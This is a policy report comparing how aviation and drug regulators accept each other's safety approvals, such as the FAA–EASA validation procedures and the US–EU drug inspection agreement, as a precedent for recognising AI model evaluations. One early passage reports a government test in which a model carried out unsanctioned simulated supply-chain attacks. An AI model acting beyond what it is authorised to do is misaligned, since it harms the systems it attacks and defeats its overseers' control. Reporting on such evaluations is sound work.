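# Mutual recognition of aviation and drug safety approvals as a precedent for AI

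## What does it mean for one country to accept another's safety verdict?

Under a mutual recognition agreement, each state gives legal effect to certain safety findings made by the other. States have used such agreements, and looser arrangements of the same kind, for decades in civil aviation and medicines. *Good reliance practices in regulatory decision-making for medical products* (2020), a draft guideline from the World Health Organization, traces the practice in medicines back to 1969, when the organisation began a certification scheme for drugs in international trade. Since 1995, European Union countries have had a formal procedure for recognising each other's marketing authorisations, the permissions to sell a medicine in a given territory.

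The Boeing 737 MAX 10 illustrates what such acceptance involves. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the aircraft on 20 October 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. aviation regulator approves long-delayed 737 Max 10 for service* (2026). The first airline due to receive it is WestJet, a Canadian carrier, which cannot fly it on the American approval alone. In December, *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026) reported that Canada's regulator had been making its own test flights and expected to finish its review early in 2027. Canada is checking a design that the FAA has already approved, rather than certifying the aircraft from scratch. Its review covers safety features that Canadian officials demanded after two fatal crashes of a smaller MAX. European-certified aircraft also enter American service. The European authority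 certified the Airbus A321XLR in July 2024 (Airbus, 2025), and AirlineGeeks' *American Debuts A321XLR* describes American Airlines' first flight with one, from New York to Los Angeles.

On 28 September 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, published a test of GPT-6 Astra, a model from the American company OpenAI. In simulations the model carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. An aviation authority with a comparable worry about an aircraft could ground it. The institute has no such power, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it cannot even require companies to hand over their models for testing. Other governments did not have to decide whether to accept the British result either. A company can offer a model over the internet in many countries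 at once, and most of them have no official check in which a foreign verdict would count.

The contrast raises the questions of how states come to accept a foreign safety finding without repeating the tests, and whether that acceptance can hold between states that distrust each other, above all the United States and China. The aviation model already has advocates in AI policy. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack propose that an international body certify states' AI regulation, modeled partly on ICAO, the United Nations agency that sets minimum standards for civil aviation.

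### The five parts of a safety verdict

The judgement that a product is "safe enough to sell" has five parts: a standard for what counts as safe enough, evidence about whether the product meets it, an assessor who weighs that evidence, the assessor's finding, and the decision that follows to grant or refuse permission to sell or operate the product.

The table compares these parts across the three fields. The most relevant assessors in aviation are the American FAA, the EU's EASA and China's CAAC. In medicines, they are the American FDA, the EU's EMA and China's NMPA.

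| Part | Airliner | Medicine | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Airworthiness rules | Rules on quality, safety and efficacy | Mostly thresholds that developers write for themselves |
| Evidence | Engineering analysis, ground tests, test flights | Laboratory work, clinical trials, factory inspections | Tests of what the model can do or how it behaves |
| Assessor | FAA, EASA, CAAC | FDA, EMA, NMPA | The developer, sometimes with a government institute |
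| Finding | The design meets the rules (a type certificate) | The benefits outweigh the risks | A measurement, usually with no official pass mark |
| Permission | A certificate of airworthiness for each aircraft | A marketing authorisation | In most countries, none needed |

Different bodies can handle these parts even within one jurisdiction. In the European Union, the EMA assesses a new medicine under the centralised procedure, but the European Commission grants the authorisation. The separation can be much greater between countries, because a state can rely on a foreign authority for one part and do the rest itself.

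Countries can share a safety standard without accepting each other's verdicts. Regulators and drug companies agree on common technical guidelines through the ICH, an international council for medicines, so a manufacturer can prepare much the same file for several regions. Each authority still reads the file and decides for itself. A country can also use another's evidence but draw its own conclusion. The FDA does this with European reports on drug factories, so American and European officials may start from the same facts and take different enforcement action.

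A country can accept another's assessors while keeping its own safety standard. Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, describe agreements under which a body in the exporting country tests a product against the importing country's rules. These agreements have proved expensive, because assessors have to master two rulebooks and companies still pay for two rounds of tests and sometimes for separate production lines. By 2004, Nicolaidis and Shaffer report, the European Commission had concluded from experience that this form of agreement was unattainable, and it favoured agreements based on equivalent or common standards.

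A state may also accept a foreign finding but insist on issuing its own approval. In its account of the EU–US aviation agreement, EASA distinguishes "acceptance", where the first authority's approval is already valid in the second system, from "streamlined validation", where the second authority issues its own approval without doing any technical work. The difference is only legal, but it matters if something goes wrong later, because an authority that has issued its own certificate can suspend it.

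In the Cassis de Dijon case of 1979, the European Court of Justice held that Germany had to admit a French blackcurrant liqueur it had kept out on consumer-protection grounds, since a label would protect German consumers well enough. Germany had to accept the result of the French standard, a product lawfully on sale in France, but did not have to adopt that standard for its own producers.

### From full re-testing to automatic acceptance

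A country can accept another's safety verdict to different degrees. At the low end, it repeats the other country's work. FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023) says that before the United States and the European Union began to use each other's drug factory inspections, both sides sometimes inspected the same plant in the same year, even if it had a strong record.

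Reliance means that a regulator uses another regulator's work but still makes its own decision. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026) describes how Singapore does this for medical devices. A manufacturer that already has approval from an authority on Singapore's list sends proof of that approval and a summary of the technical file. The device must have essentially the same intended use as the one approved abroad. Singapore's regulator then does a shorter review, can ask for more information, and makes the final decision itself.

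In aviation, validation is one authority's limited review of a design that another authority has already certified. The authority that certified the design is called the certificating authority, and the one reviewing it is the validating authority. The validating authority chooses what to examine according to risk instead of rechecking every finding. Canada's review of the 737 MAX 10 is a validation, and its test flights show that a limited review can still involve a good deal of work.

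In the strongest form of recognition, one country accepts another's verdict automatically. Under an agreement with Australia, Britain accepts "without further review" some certificates that the Australian regulator issues to Australian medical device makers, according to the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF).

WHO treats recognition as the most complete form of reliance, while other writers treat the two as separate. In practice, under reliance the second authority still makes its own decision and is responsible for it, however much it uses the first authority's work, while under recognition it applies the first authority's decision.

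WHO's 2020 draft sets out four steps in the middle of the range for medicines. A regulator may confirm that the product is the same one the foreign authority assessed. It may check whether the foreign conclusions hold locally, given different patterns of disease or a climate in which the drug might spoil. It may do a shortened review of the data, using the foreign report, or share the work of assessment with other authorities from the start. WHO also cautions, in a point that applies well beyond medicines, that regulators should rely on an original assessment and not on a decision that itself relied on someone else's. Otherwise a product could collect ten national approvals that all depend on one team's reading of the data.

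Recognition need not be mutual. Australian law lists foreign authorities whose device approvals the Australian regulator may use, whether or not those authorities accept Australian approvals, though the regulator still audits some applications and holds every device to Australian requirements. A mutual arrangement usually takes longer to build because, according to WHO's draft, it may need a binding treaty and the two sides normally have to show first that their systems are equivalent. Nicolaidis and Shaffer describe mutual recognition as a transfer of regulatory authority from the country that imports a product to the country it comes from, and they stress that states always attach conditions to the transfer.

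Countries sometimes accept foreign rules without deciding to. Nicolaidis and Shaffer observe that importing countries have long accepted foreign labour and environmental laws by default, by letting in goods made under them. Foreign AI models now enter most countries in roughly this way. A government whose citizens use an American model has not judged the American or British tests to be adequate, and in most cases it has no test of its own to waive. Recognition of the kind used for aircraft starts later, when a state has its own requirement and agrees to treat a foreign finding as meeting it.

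### Why shared standards do not produce recognition

Harmonisation means making the technical requirements of different states the same or compatible. It does not guarantee recognition, because a state may still doubt whether a foreign assessor applied the shared rules competently or honestly.

Nicolaidis and Shaffer build their account on this distinction between the standard and what they call conformity assessment, which means checking a product against the standard. Common standards help because officials more easily trust procedures they know, but an importing state that does not accept foreign checks will still repeat them. States can settle anywhere between writing common rules and accepting each other's different ones, but they have fewer options for checking. Without a world enforcement agency, which Nicolaidis and Shaffer consider unlikely, each state either checks products itself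 or accepts another's checks.

American and European drug factory inspectors follow essentially the same good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules, which set quality standards for making medicines. But the FDA warns that two inspectors who visit the same plant at different times may record different things, since inspections are "a snapshot in time". If that can happen between two well-funded inspectorates with nearly the same rules, a country can learn very little about an unfamiliar inspectorate from the fact that their written rules are identical.

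Accepting another country's safety verdict does not strictly require harmonisation. IMDRF notes that regulators can run reliance programmes without it, and the FDA does not require foreign inspectorates to follow the same procedures as its own. The accepting country needs good reason to believe that the foreign assessor would catch the problems its own assessors would. Common rules make that easier to establish, but they are not enough to establish it.

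### Who the assessors are

In aviation and medicines, public authorities with legal powers assess safety. An aviation authority examines the manufacturer's designs and test results and can refuse or withdraw a certificate. A medicines authority reviews trial data, inspects factories and can keep a drug off the market. Such a body needs roughly what the FDA requires of a "capable" foreign inspectorate: legal power to inspect against a set standard, trained inspectors and the money to employ them, control of conflicts of interest, and the means to act when it finds a danger.

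The assessors of AI are newer and have much less power. They mainly assess frontier models, which are AI models at or near the most capable at the time. They rely mainly on AI evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves, as evidence about its safety. In one British evaluation, a model has to work through a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps. The AI Security Institute found that the first model to complete it, Claude Mythos Preview from the American company Anthropic, did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The result measures a skill that is relevant to safety, but the model neither passed nor failed because no legal standard applies to the number of steps.

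The AI Security Institute, which ran this test, is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was founded in 2023 and, by its own count, has studied more than 30 frontier systems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers, and that it hopes to help develop practices that could later inform formal standards. American testing is also voluntary, at least for hacking ability. The White House completed a framework for those tests in the summer, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

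For now, the closest thing to a standard comes from the developers. OpenAI's internal rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, defines a "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems with no human help. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that level based on its preliminary evaluations, and that it had stepped up testing of its safeguards. Because OpenAI set the threshold, ran the evaluations and interpreted the results, a foreign government that accepted this verdict would be accepting a company's assessment of its own product.

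## How does one aviation authority accept an aircraft that another has certified?

Under Article 33 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, every member state must accept an aircraft's certificate of airworthiness as valid if it comes from the state where the aircraft is registered, but only if that state's requirements meet or exceed ICAO's minimum standards. *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence*, South Africa's paper for ICAO's assembly, quotes the article.

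A certificate of airworthiness covers one individual aircraft, so Article 33 works well for visiting aircraft. A Boeing on the American register can land in Paris on its American certificate. If a French airline buys the same aircraft and moves it to the French register, France becomes the state of registry and has to issue its own certificate. For that it needs a finding that the design meets European rules, and Article 33 does not oblige Europe to accept the FAA's approval of the design. This is why an American airline could in principle fly a 737 MAX 10 to Calgary on its American certificate, while WestJet has to wait for Canada's review.

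States use bilateral agreements to set out how their aviation authorities accept each other's certifications. The United States used to make these agreements with European countries one at a time, and the oldest on the official list is a 1957 exchange of notes with Spain. In 2008 it signed a single agreement with what was then the European Community. EASA's *Consolidated Version of the Agreement Between the USA and the EU* (2025) contains the amended text, including annexes on airworthiness, maintenance, pilot licences and flight simulators.

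### What the US–EU agreement commits each side to

The main promise, in Article 4, is that each side accepts the findings and approvals that the other's authority makes, on the terms in the annexes. Unless an annex provides otherwise, neither side accepts the other's standards or technical rules, so the FAA accepts EASA's judgement that a European aircraft meets *American* rules.

The need to master two rulebooks has hampered such agreements in other industries, but it is less of a burden in aviation because the rulebooks overlap so much. Each authority publishes a list of its "significant standards differences", the requirements that would force a foreign manufacturer to change the design or a manual, run extra tests or accept limits on how the aircraft operates. The other authority's assessors can concentrate on those.

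Article 4 also covers delegated findings, because neither authority checks every part of every aircraft with its own staff. The FAA appoints designees, some of whom work for the manufacturers, to make findings on its behalf. EASA approves companies as design and production organisations and lets them do part of the work. Each side gives the other's delegated findings the same validity as findings made by the other authority itself, so EASA may be relying on the judgment of a Boeing engineer. This recognition covers delegation systems that existed when the agreement took effect. Newer systems must first go through confidence-building measures.

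A company's own employees may make the judgment, as in OpenAI's assessment of Astra, but aviation designees apply public rules and answer to an authority that can end the delegation.

Under Article 5, the two sides write an annex only once they agree that their standards, rules, practices and procedures are "sufficiently compatible". They do not have to be identical, and the annex deals with the technical differences that remain. Compatibility can also wear away as rules and staff change, which is presumably why other articles give each side a continuing view of the other's system:

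- Article 7 allows each authority to take part in the other's internal quality audits and inspections. The airworthiness annex makes this a right.
- Article 9 commits both sides to share information about accidents and incidents on request, and to exchange other safety data.
- Article 13 commits each authority to help the other gain "unimpeded access" to the companies it regulates. EASA inspectors who want to see an American factory can call on the FAA for help.

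Under Article 15, both sides keep the power to protect their own public. Each can choose its level of safety, change its rules and act immediately against a danger. A side that takes immediate action must inform the other as soon as practicable, and no later than 15 days afterward. An authority could therefore ground an aircraft before sending the formal notice.

A disagreement about whether to accept a finding moves more slowly. Under Article 17, either side can ask for consultations, which must begin within 45 days. If the two authorities cannot settle the matter themselves, they can refer it to the Bilateral Oversight Board, which the FAA and the European Commission chair together. The Board decides by consensus, with one vote for each side, and no outside arbitrator can break a tie. If talks fail, Article 18 allows either side to suspend its acceptance of the disputed findings with 30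 days' written notice. Approvals from before the suspension takes effect stay valid, so airlines do not lose the certificates of aircraft they already fly. Either side can also end the agreement with 60 days' notice. Both sides can probably make the promise in Article 4 more easily because they can suspend acceptance or leave the agreement on such short notice.

### How a design gets from one system to the other

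The treaty leaves the working details to the FAA and EASA, which set them out in their *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*. The seventh revision dates from October 2023 and was amended in June 2025.

To benefit from the agreement, an American company has to apply to the FAA for the original approval and a European one to EASA, so neither can choose the easier regulator. The home authority, called the certificating authority, checks that the project is eligible for validation, classifies it as "Basic" or "Non-Basic", and sends the validating authority a file if it needs to see one. The validating authority has to work with that classification, so the certificating authority in effect decides how much scrutiny its own work will get. If the validating authority's staff disagree, they can mark the project for a later audit, but in the meantime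 they must treat the classification as correct.

The criteria limit its discretion. A major design change is Non-Basic if it meets any one of ten conditions, several of which concern novelty. The change may involve technology that is new to the validating authority as a whole, not just to the particular team. It may also use familiar technology in a way that casts doubt on the usual assumptions about it, or rely on a method of proving compliance that the two authorities have not agreed on before.

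A change is also Non-Basic if it needs a new exemption, a new finding that an alternative is equally safe, or a new "special condition", which is an extra rule that an authority writes for an unusual design feature. A change is Non-Basic too if it touches anything on the validating authority's published list of safety emphasis items, or affects certain safety orders that authority has issued. The remaining Non-Basic changes are those that affect noise and emissions in certain ways, those that appreciably affect crew training and similar operating data, those that the certificating authority has classed as "significant" under its ordinary rules, and any others it chooses to label Non-Basic.

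Every new type certificate is Non-Basic unless it is for a piston engine or a propeller. Those are also Non-Basic if they need a new exemption, special condition or equivalent-safety finding.

The classification leads to one of three routes. The limits on time in the table come from the airworthiness annex of the treaty.

| Route | What goes through it | What the validating authority does | Limit on its involvement |
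|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Minor changes, repairs, standard equipment, most replacement parts, and Basic major changes that leave the certificate as it was | Nothing beforehand; it audits a sample each year | No application and no fee |
| Streamlined validation | Basic piston engines and propellers, and Basic changes that require a new or revised certificate or data sheet | Checks that the file is complete and issues its own approval | 8 hours of work and 20 working days for a type certificate; 4 hours and 15 working days for a change |
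| Technical validation | New aircraft types, turbine engines and all Non-Basic changes | Examines the areas in a work plan, then issues its own approval | 25% of the actions that a full certification would take |

The work plan keeps technical validation from becoming a second certification. In it, the validating authority lists the areas it will examine, which must fall within the criteria that made the project Non-Basic. The certificating authority makes the findings on everything else, against the validating authority's rules. If the validating authority adds an area outside the criteria, the certificating authority is supposed to challenge it through the dispute process.

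Even within a listed area, staff need a justification and a manager's approval to read a test report. The usual justification is that the issue is new to their authority and calls for judgement, or that it is sensitive, typically because of an accident involving a similar design. The authority can also decide, after reading the application, that it need not look further. It then skips the work plan and asks for the certificating authority's statement of compliance.

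### A cabin bracket and a new airliner

Suppose Airbus redesigns the bracket that holds a reading light. A change counts as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. EASA also requires that it have no possible effect on noise or emissions. The new bracket meets these conditions. Once the European system approves it, the approval is valid in the United States immediately, without the FAA receiving an application or reviewing the change.

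The FAA might still review the bracket's approval later. Each year EASA supplies a list of the approvals the FAA has accepted this way, and the FAA picks some to audit on paper. If it finds that EASA misapplied the procedures, the two authorities can improve training or revise the criteria. They agreed not to use an audit to question an approval already given unless the audit reveals an unsafe condition or a breach of the environmental rules.

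Validating a new airliner takes much more work. Suppose Boeing designs one with a type of flight control that neither authority has certified before, and asks for European validation while the FAA is still certifying it. The project is Non-Basic because it needs a new type certificate. The FAA sends EASA a description of the aircraft, a compliance checklist, an account of every unusual feature and a list of all exemptions and special conditions. The package also lists the European customers and delivery dates. EASA's engineers then attend briefings on how Boeing intends to show compliance, and use what they learn to settle the work plan.

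The flight control goes on the plan because the technology is new to EASA and will probably need a special condition. EASA can adopt the FAA's condition or write its own, and it can reasonably ask to read the test reports. A conventional hydraulic pump that meets none of the criteria stays off the plan, and the FAA determines that it satisfies European rules without EASA checking.

EASA's pilots will normally fly the aircraft too, but the procedures bar them from using these flights to repeat the FAA's compliance work. The pilots fly to find problems that nobody could have noticed before there was an aircraft to fly, to help decide what training is needed and which equipment is allowed to be out of order at take-off, and to learn enough about the aircraft to support a European fleet.

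EASA stays more closely involved in noise and emissions testing. It must receive the test plans at least 90 days beforehand, and its staff or authorised representatives must witness the tests. It also reviews most of the data on crew and mechanic training itself, because the FAA has no equivalent approval.

When EASA has finished, it tells the FAA that it is ready for a statement of compliance. The FAA certifies in writing that the airliner meets the European requirements, and EASA issues its own type certificate for the design, in addition to the FAA's. Each aircraft that Boeing delivers to a European airline also needs an American export certificate. The authority of the country where the aircraft is registered issues its certificate of airworthiness, which is the certificate that Article 33 covers.

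### What happens after import

After approval, the two authorities keep working together for as long as the aircraft is in service. The authority that certified the design collects reports of failures, investigates suspected dangers and issues airworthiness directives, which are binding orders to inspect, repair or modify aircraft. It must warn the other authority before publishing an emergency directive. The other authority normally issues its own order requiring the same remedy, but the country of registry makes the final decision about aircraft on its register.

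The validating authority can also issue a directive on its own. If EASA sees a danger in an American design that the FAA has not addressed, it first consults the FAA. If the FAA agrees, the FAA issues the directive. If the FAA disagrees, it explains why in writing, and EASA considers the explanation and decides whether to issue its own directive. Before issuing one, EASA holds a call with managers from both authorities so that the disagreement does not come as a surprise.

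EASA defers to the FAA in some cases where the FAA does not defer to EASA. When the FAA revokes the type certificate of an American design, EASA revokes its own certificate once notified, but when EASA revokes the certificate of a European design, the FAA investigates and decides for itself. EASA also automatically accepts many of the alternative ways of complying with a directive that the FAA approves for American products, whereas the FAA has to approve all such alternatives itself.

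### How the second authority's share shrank

The FAA and EASA built this system one category at a time, starting with items whose failure would do the least harm. According to their *EASA-FAA Certification Oversight Board Validation Improvement Roadmap* (2018), the first procedures, in May 2011, covered repairs to non-critical components and the release certificates that accompany parts. A 2013 revision clarified and reduced the validating authority's role and put more pressure on it to rely on the certificating authority.

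The two authorities went further in large part because of their workload. Both had more domestic projects to certify, and both were receiving validation requests from China, India, Japan, Russia and elsewhere. According to the slides in EASA and FAA's *EASA/FAA Validation Improvement Roadmap* (2018), the Bilateral Oversight Board set a target in 2015 to cut the time and cost of validation by 2022 to 20% of what they had been under the first procedures of 2011. The ultimate objective of the roadmap, which the authorities first signed in February 2016, was full acceptance, with no technical assessment and no second approval.

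Standard equipment and low-risk modifications came next, in September 2015. The authorities signed the sixth revision of the procedures, a bigger step, on 22 September 2017. It extended acceptance to all repair designs, removed the last restrictions on standard equipment and opened the streamlined route to piston engines and propellers, as Aviation Today (2017) reported. It also made the work plan compulsory whenever the validating authority got involved. The authorities delayed the revision's start by six months to train their staff.

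AIN's *FAA, EASA Sign Agreement To Lower Validation Costs* (2018) described a June 2018 Board decision that tied validation fees to the amount of work the validating authority does. Acceptance became free, and for streamlined validation the authority could charge for no more than the eight or four hours in the table. For Non-Basic projects, the fee would fall to 25% of what a full certification costs. This gave both authorities a financial reason to stop reviewing, or at least removed their financial reward for reviewing longer.

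However, the 25% limit takes effect only when the Board confirms that both authorities have cut their involvement to the agreed level. Until then, the fee is 95% of the full price. In March 2019 the Board confirmed the reduction for Basic supplemental type certificates, which approve major modifications to existing designs, and in November 2020 it extended the limits to all Basic design changes. The list of decisions that EASA published in February 2025 includes no such confirmation for Non-Basic projects, so a company seeking validation of a new airliner was apparently still paying the 95% fee nearly seven years after the agreement on fees.

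Progress on the largest aircraft also stalled. Under the 2018 roadmap, the eighth revision of the procedures was to streamline validation for small aeroplanes, small helicopters and turbine engines, and the ninth was to extend this to every type of product, including airliners. Neither revision had appeared when the roadmap's term ended in 2022. Meanwhile, after the 737 MAX crashes, EASA's head told the European Parliament that the agency would increase its independent review of American projects, according to AIN's *Dickson* (2021).

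EASA and the FAA declared in their *Bilateral Enhancement Roadmap* (2023), which covers the years to 2027, that they had achieved the major goals of the earlier plan, but they gave no figure for the 20% target. They listed streamlined validation of large aeroplanes and large helicopters among the items still open, but left both out of the new timetable for streamlined validation. The earliest date in that timetable was 2026, for small piston-engined aeroplanes. Small turbine aeroplanes, small helicopters and turbine engines were scheduled for "2027+".

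EASA's certification director, Daeschler (2024), wrote to the FAA in *Low-risk Part 23-27 Aircraft* to set out a quicker, lighter process for light aircraft that both authorities consider low-risk. In the February 2026 version, these include conventional gliders, balloons, many small aeroplanes, and small helicopters with a single main rotor. Aircraft with electric or hybrid propulsion do not normally qualify.

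A new type in this group still goes to the validating authority, which reviews only the flight manual, the maintenance instructions, the noise and emissions data, and anything that needs a new special condition or method of compliance. It has two months to comment. The authorities plan to drop the routine review of manuals after two years if reviewers are no longer finding problems. They hope to move to automatic acceptance after that, which would require amending the treaty. For now, they are recording the faults they find in each other's manuals and training staff to avoid them. The findings from each project will also help show whether the remaining review is worth keeping.

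The amendment that the FAA and EASA signed in June 2025 added rules for narrower cases. It lets American repair shops with European approval use some new parts without the standard FAA release form, if other documents trace them to their approved manufacturers. It also created a shortcut for used light aircraft that enter Europe with an American modification, if the modification's owner cannot or will not seek European approval. EASA can now approve the modification for that one aircraft after checking the paperwork and looking for known safety problems.

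At their annual conference in June 2026, the two authorities promised closer cooperation at all levels, more sharing of safety and operational data, and simpler approval of advanced aviation technologies. Their leaders will meet regularly to review progress. The commitments listed in FAA (2026) include no new target for reducing involvement in validation, and no date by which one authority could accept a new airliner from the other without a technical review.

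## Why do the US and EU share drug factory inspections but not drug approvals?

Since July 2019 the FDA has recognised the drug factory inspectorates of every EU country for human medicines, though two of them only in part. The EU also recognises the FDA's inspectorate. But neither side accepts the other's decision to approve a medicine. The FDA and the EMA each review a new cancer drug, even if one factory supplies both markets and only one team has inspected it.

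### The agreement that stalled

The United States and what was then the European Community signed a mutual recognition agreement in May 1998. One of its six annexes covered drug factory inspections, while others covered goods such as telecommunications equipment and pleasure boats. From 1 December 1998, the two sides had three years to assess each other's inspection systems. The Europeans had one system to assess, while the FDA had fifteen. In October 1998, an FDA deputy commissioner told a congressional hearing that the agency expected to finish assessing two or three countries in that time, according to The Tan Sheet's *FDA Expects To Finish Several EU GMP Equivalency Determinations in 3 Years*.

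A more basic problem was that the FDA had not worked out how to decide whether a foreign system was "equivalent", according to *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999) by GAO, Congress's auditor. The annex listed about 30 criteria, from the power to remove products from the market to adequate staffing, but the FDA had not settled how to apply them or which features of its own system a foreign one needed to share. Its assessment teams were to work that out as they went along. The FDA expected the work to cost about $10 million and take some 125 staff-years by the end of the first operational year. The two sides had also not agreed on what good manufacturing practice meant, and ended up keeping two definitions.

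The FDA audited its first member state in 2001, the year the transition was due to end. By then, European officials had audited the FDA with a positive result, according to the FDA's *CDER Report to the Nation*. The Europeans repeatedly asked for a programme to evaluate the remaining countries, most recently in March 2003. In October 2004 the FDA still seemed to be considering the request, according to the European Commission's *Mutual Recognition Agreements (MRAs) and Key Elements* (2004). The system the two sides used to warn each other of dangerous products was about the only part of the agreement that worked.

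Europe's other agreements on factory inspections were working better. Those with Australia and New Zealand had operated since 1999 for human medicines, and those with Switzerland, Canada and Japan began between 2002 and 2004, although Japan's covered a limited range of products. They relied mainly on certificates that a factory complied with the rules. The FDA does not issue such certificates, and the National Academies' *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020) identifies the American agreement as the one that relies on inspection reports instead.

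Reports are more useful than certificates because the reader can see what the inspector found. They also contain commercial secrets, which the FDA had to black out before sending the reports to Europe. In 2004, ten more countries, most of them formerly communist, joined the EU. According to Pharmaceutical Technology's *EU–US Mutual Recognition Agreement on GMP Inspections* (2017), the FDA's doubts about whether all the national authorities were competent then became critical.

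### What changed after 2012

In 2012 Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act, which dealt with the legal basis for recognition and the problem of secrecy. One provision, now in the US Code under the title *Recognition of foreign government inspections*, lets the FDA make agreements to recognise another government's inspections once the FDA determines that the inspectors can meet US requirements. The FDA can then use the inspection results as evidence that a factory complies with US law.

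The act also lets the FDA share certain trade secrets from inspections without asking the company. The FDA must first certify that the foreign government has the "authority and demonstrated ability" to protect them, and then get its written promise to do so.

American officials now had to judge a foreign inspectorate "capable" instead of "equivalent". The change of word probably mattered less than it seems, because the 1998 *Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices (GMPs)* had already allowed equivalent systems to have different procedures. The FDA had lacked a workable way to examine so many authorities. The EU already audited its own inspectorates, and in September 2014 it invited the FDA to watch. By the end of 2016 the FDA had observed 12 of these audits, five of them in Eastern Europe.

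The revised annex, published in *Decision No 1/2017* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2017), also set deadlines. Recognition would begin on 1 November 2017 if the FDA had assessed at least eight national authorities by then. The whole annex would lapse if the FDA received complete files on time but had not assessed all 28 authorities by 15 July 2019. The FDA therefore could not approve only the authorities it already trusted and leave the rest waiting, as had in effect happened after 2001.

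### Assessing 28 inspectorates

Each assessment began with an EU audit that the FDA could observe. The auditors used 78 indicators based on those of PIC/S, an international network of drug inspectorates. They also watched the authority's own inspectors inspect a factory.

The national authority then sent the FDA a file containing the audit report and any corrective measures, four inspection reports, the training records of the inspectors involved, the authority's procedures for finalising reports, and a list of the factories it oversaw. A senior official had to sign a questionnaire on conflicts of interest. The FDA had the file translated into English and gave itself 70 days from receiving the translation to decide. It planned for two assessment teams so it could work on two countries at a time.

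If the FDA rejected an authority, it had to explain why in enough detail for the authority to fix the problem and request another assessment. Recognition also depends on continued checks. The EU must audit each recognised authority every five to six years, and the FDA may observe. If six years pass without an audit, the FDA may carry out its own.

The first eight authorities to qualify, on 1 November 2017, were those of Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, then still an EU member. Twelve more qualified in 2018 and the last eight in 2019. Germany's qualified on 26 June 2019. Slovakia's was the last, on 11 July, four days before the annex would have lapsed.

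Some of these recognitions were partial. FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* shows that Malta's recognition excludes sterile drugs, biological products and highly potent non-sterile drugs. Slovakia's covers only plants that make a single chemically synthesised active ingredient for medicines taken by mouth, so the FDA cannot rely on a Slovak inspection of a factory that fills sterile vials. With the deadline so close, limited recognition allowed the FDA to complete the list without vouching for inspectors in areas where it had not found them capable. This is an inference from the dates, but Slovakia's recognition is so narrow that it seems to have little other use.

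The EU needed to assess only the FDA. It audited the agency along the same lines as its own inspectorates, took account of earlier international audits, and compared American manufacturing rules with European ones. In June 2017 it confirmed that the FDA's inspections met an equivalent standard. EU countries share their main rules but have some discretion in applying them, so the FDA wanted to see how each country used that discretion.

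### What each side accepts

Under the annex, accepting an inspection report means relying on its "factual findings", but the penalties can still differ. If European inspectors issue a statement of non-compliance against a factory, its products can no longer be sold in the EU. An FDA warning letter about the same faults would be only an advisory notice.

The importing authority can ask for an inspection report and should receive it within 30 days. It can also ask the local authority to carry out a new inspection, and can send its own team if the local authority declines. Either side may reject a report if it is inconsistent or inadequate, or if there is other evidence of a serious problem with the product, but must give reasons. Either side can also suspend its recognition of a whole inspectorate. Both keep the right to inspect any factory themselves after giving written notice, although the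 annex says this should be exceptional.

Shared inspections are a more promising model for AI testing than drug approvals are, because AI evaluations mostly produce measurements. Two governments could accept each other's findings on how often a model completes a simulated cyberattack and still disagree about whether the company should release it. But they would face the FDA's old problem with trade secrets, since a useful report might reveal how a developer's safeguards work. AI testers also don't yet have an equivalent of the detailed and largely common manufacturing rules that drug inspectors had before they began assessing each other.

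### Fewer duplicate inspections

The best figures on the agreement's effect come from *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019). In the first two years, the FDA put off 157 inspections in the EU after reviewing European reports. European authorities carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA carried out 14 at theirs. For scale, Europe had more than 1,000 registered drug production facilities in 2017 (*FDA Moves Forward on Mutual GMP Inspections with Europe*, BioPharm International, 2017).

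So the agreement saved visits even before all the countries had joined. The numbers don't show whether European inspectors caught the problems that the FDA's would have caught, which matters more to patients. Abdoo, an FDA official, agreed that the two sides needed more than operational data. The National Academies committee had looked at recognition agreements around the world and found surprisingly little evidence on how well any of them worked.

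EU law normally requires tests on each batch of imported medicine. Since 11 July 2019, importers have been able to skip those tests for human medicines made and tested in the United States, as long as the manufacturer certifies the batch. Under the annex, this exemption could begin only after the FDA had recognised every member state, which gave the EU another reason to insist on all 28.

### How far the agreement reaches now

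The US and EU extended the agreement to veterinary medicines on 30 May 2023. The FDA recognised 16 countries' authorities that day. It completed its assessments of the rest on 29 May 2026, when batch testing on import ended for American veterinary medicines too. Several of these recognitions also have limits; Bulgaria's, for example, excludes sterile products.

A change in October 2025 may matter more because it concerns factories in third countries. An EU authority reviewing a medicine made in India, for example, can now use the FDA's report on the plant and postpone the inspection it would otherwise have required. EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026) describes this as voluntary, with EU authorities deciding case by case according to risk. It is therefore reliance rather than recognition. The annex gives the FDA the same option with European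 reports.

Many products remain outside the agreement:

| Position in June 2026 | Products |
|---|---|
| Covered | Most marketed human medicines, including biotechnology drugs; active ingredients; veterinary medicines other than immunological products |
| Possible later additions | Human vaccines, medicines derived from plasma, and products for clinical trials |
| Not covered | Human blood, plasma, tissues and organs; veterinary immunological products; advanced therapies such as gene and cell treatments |

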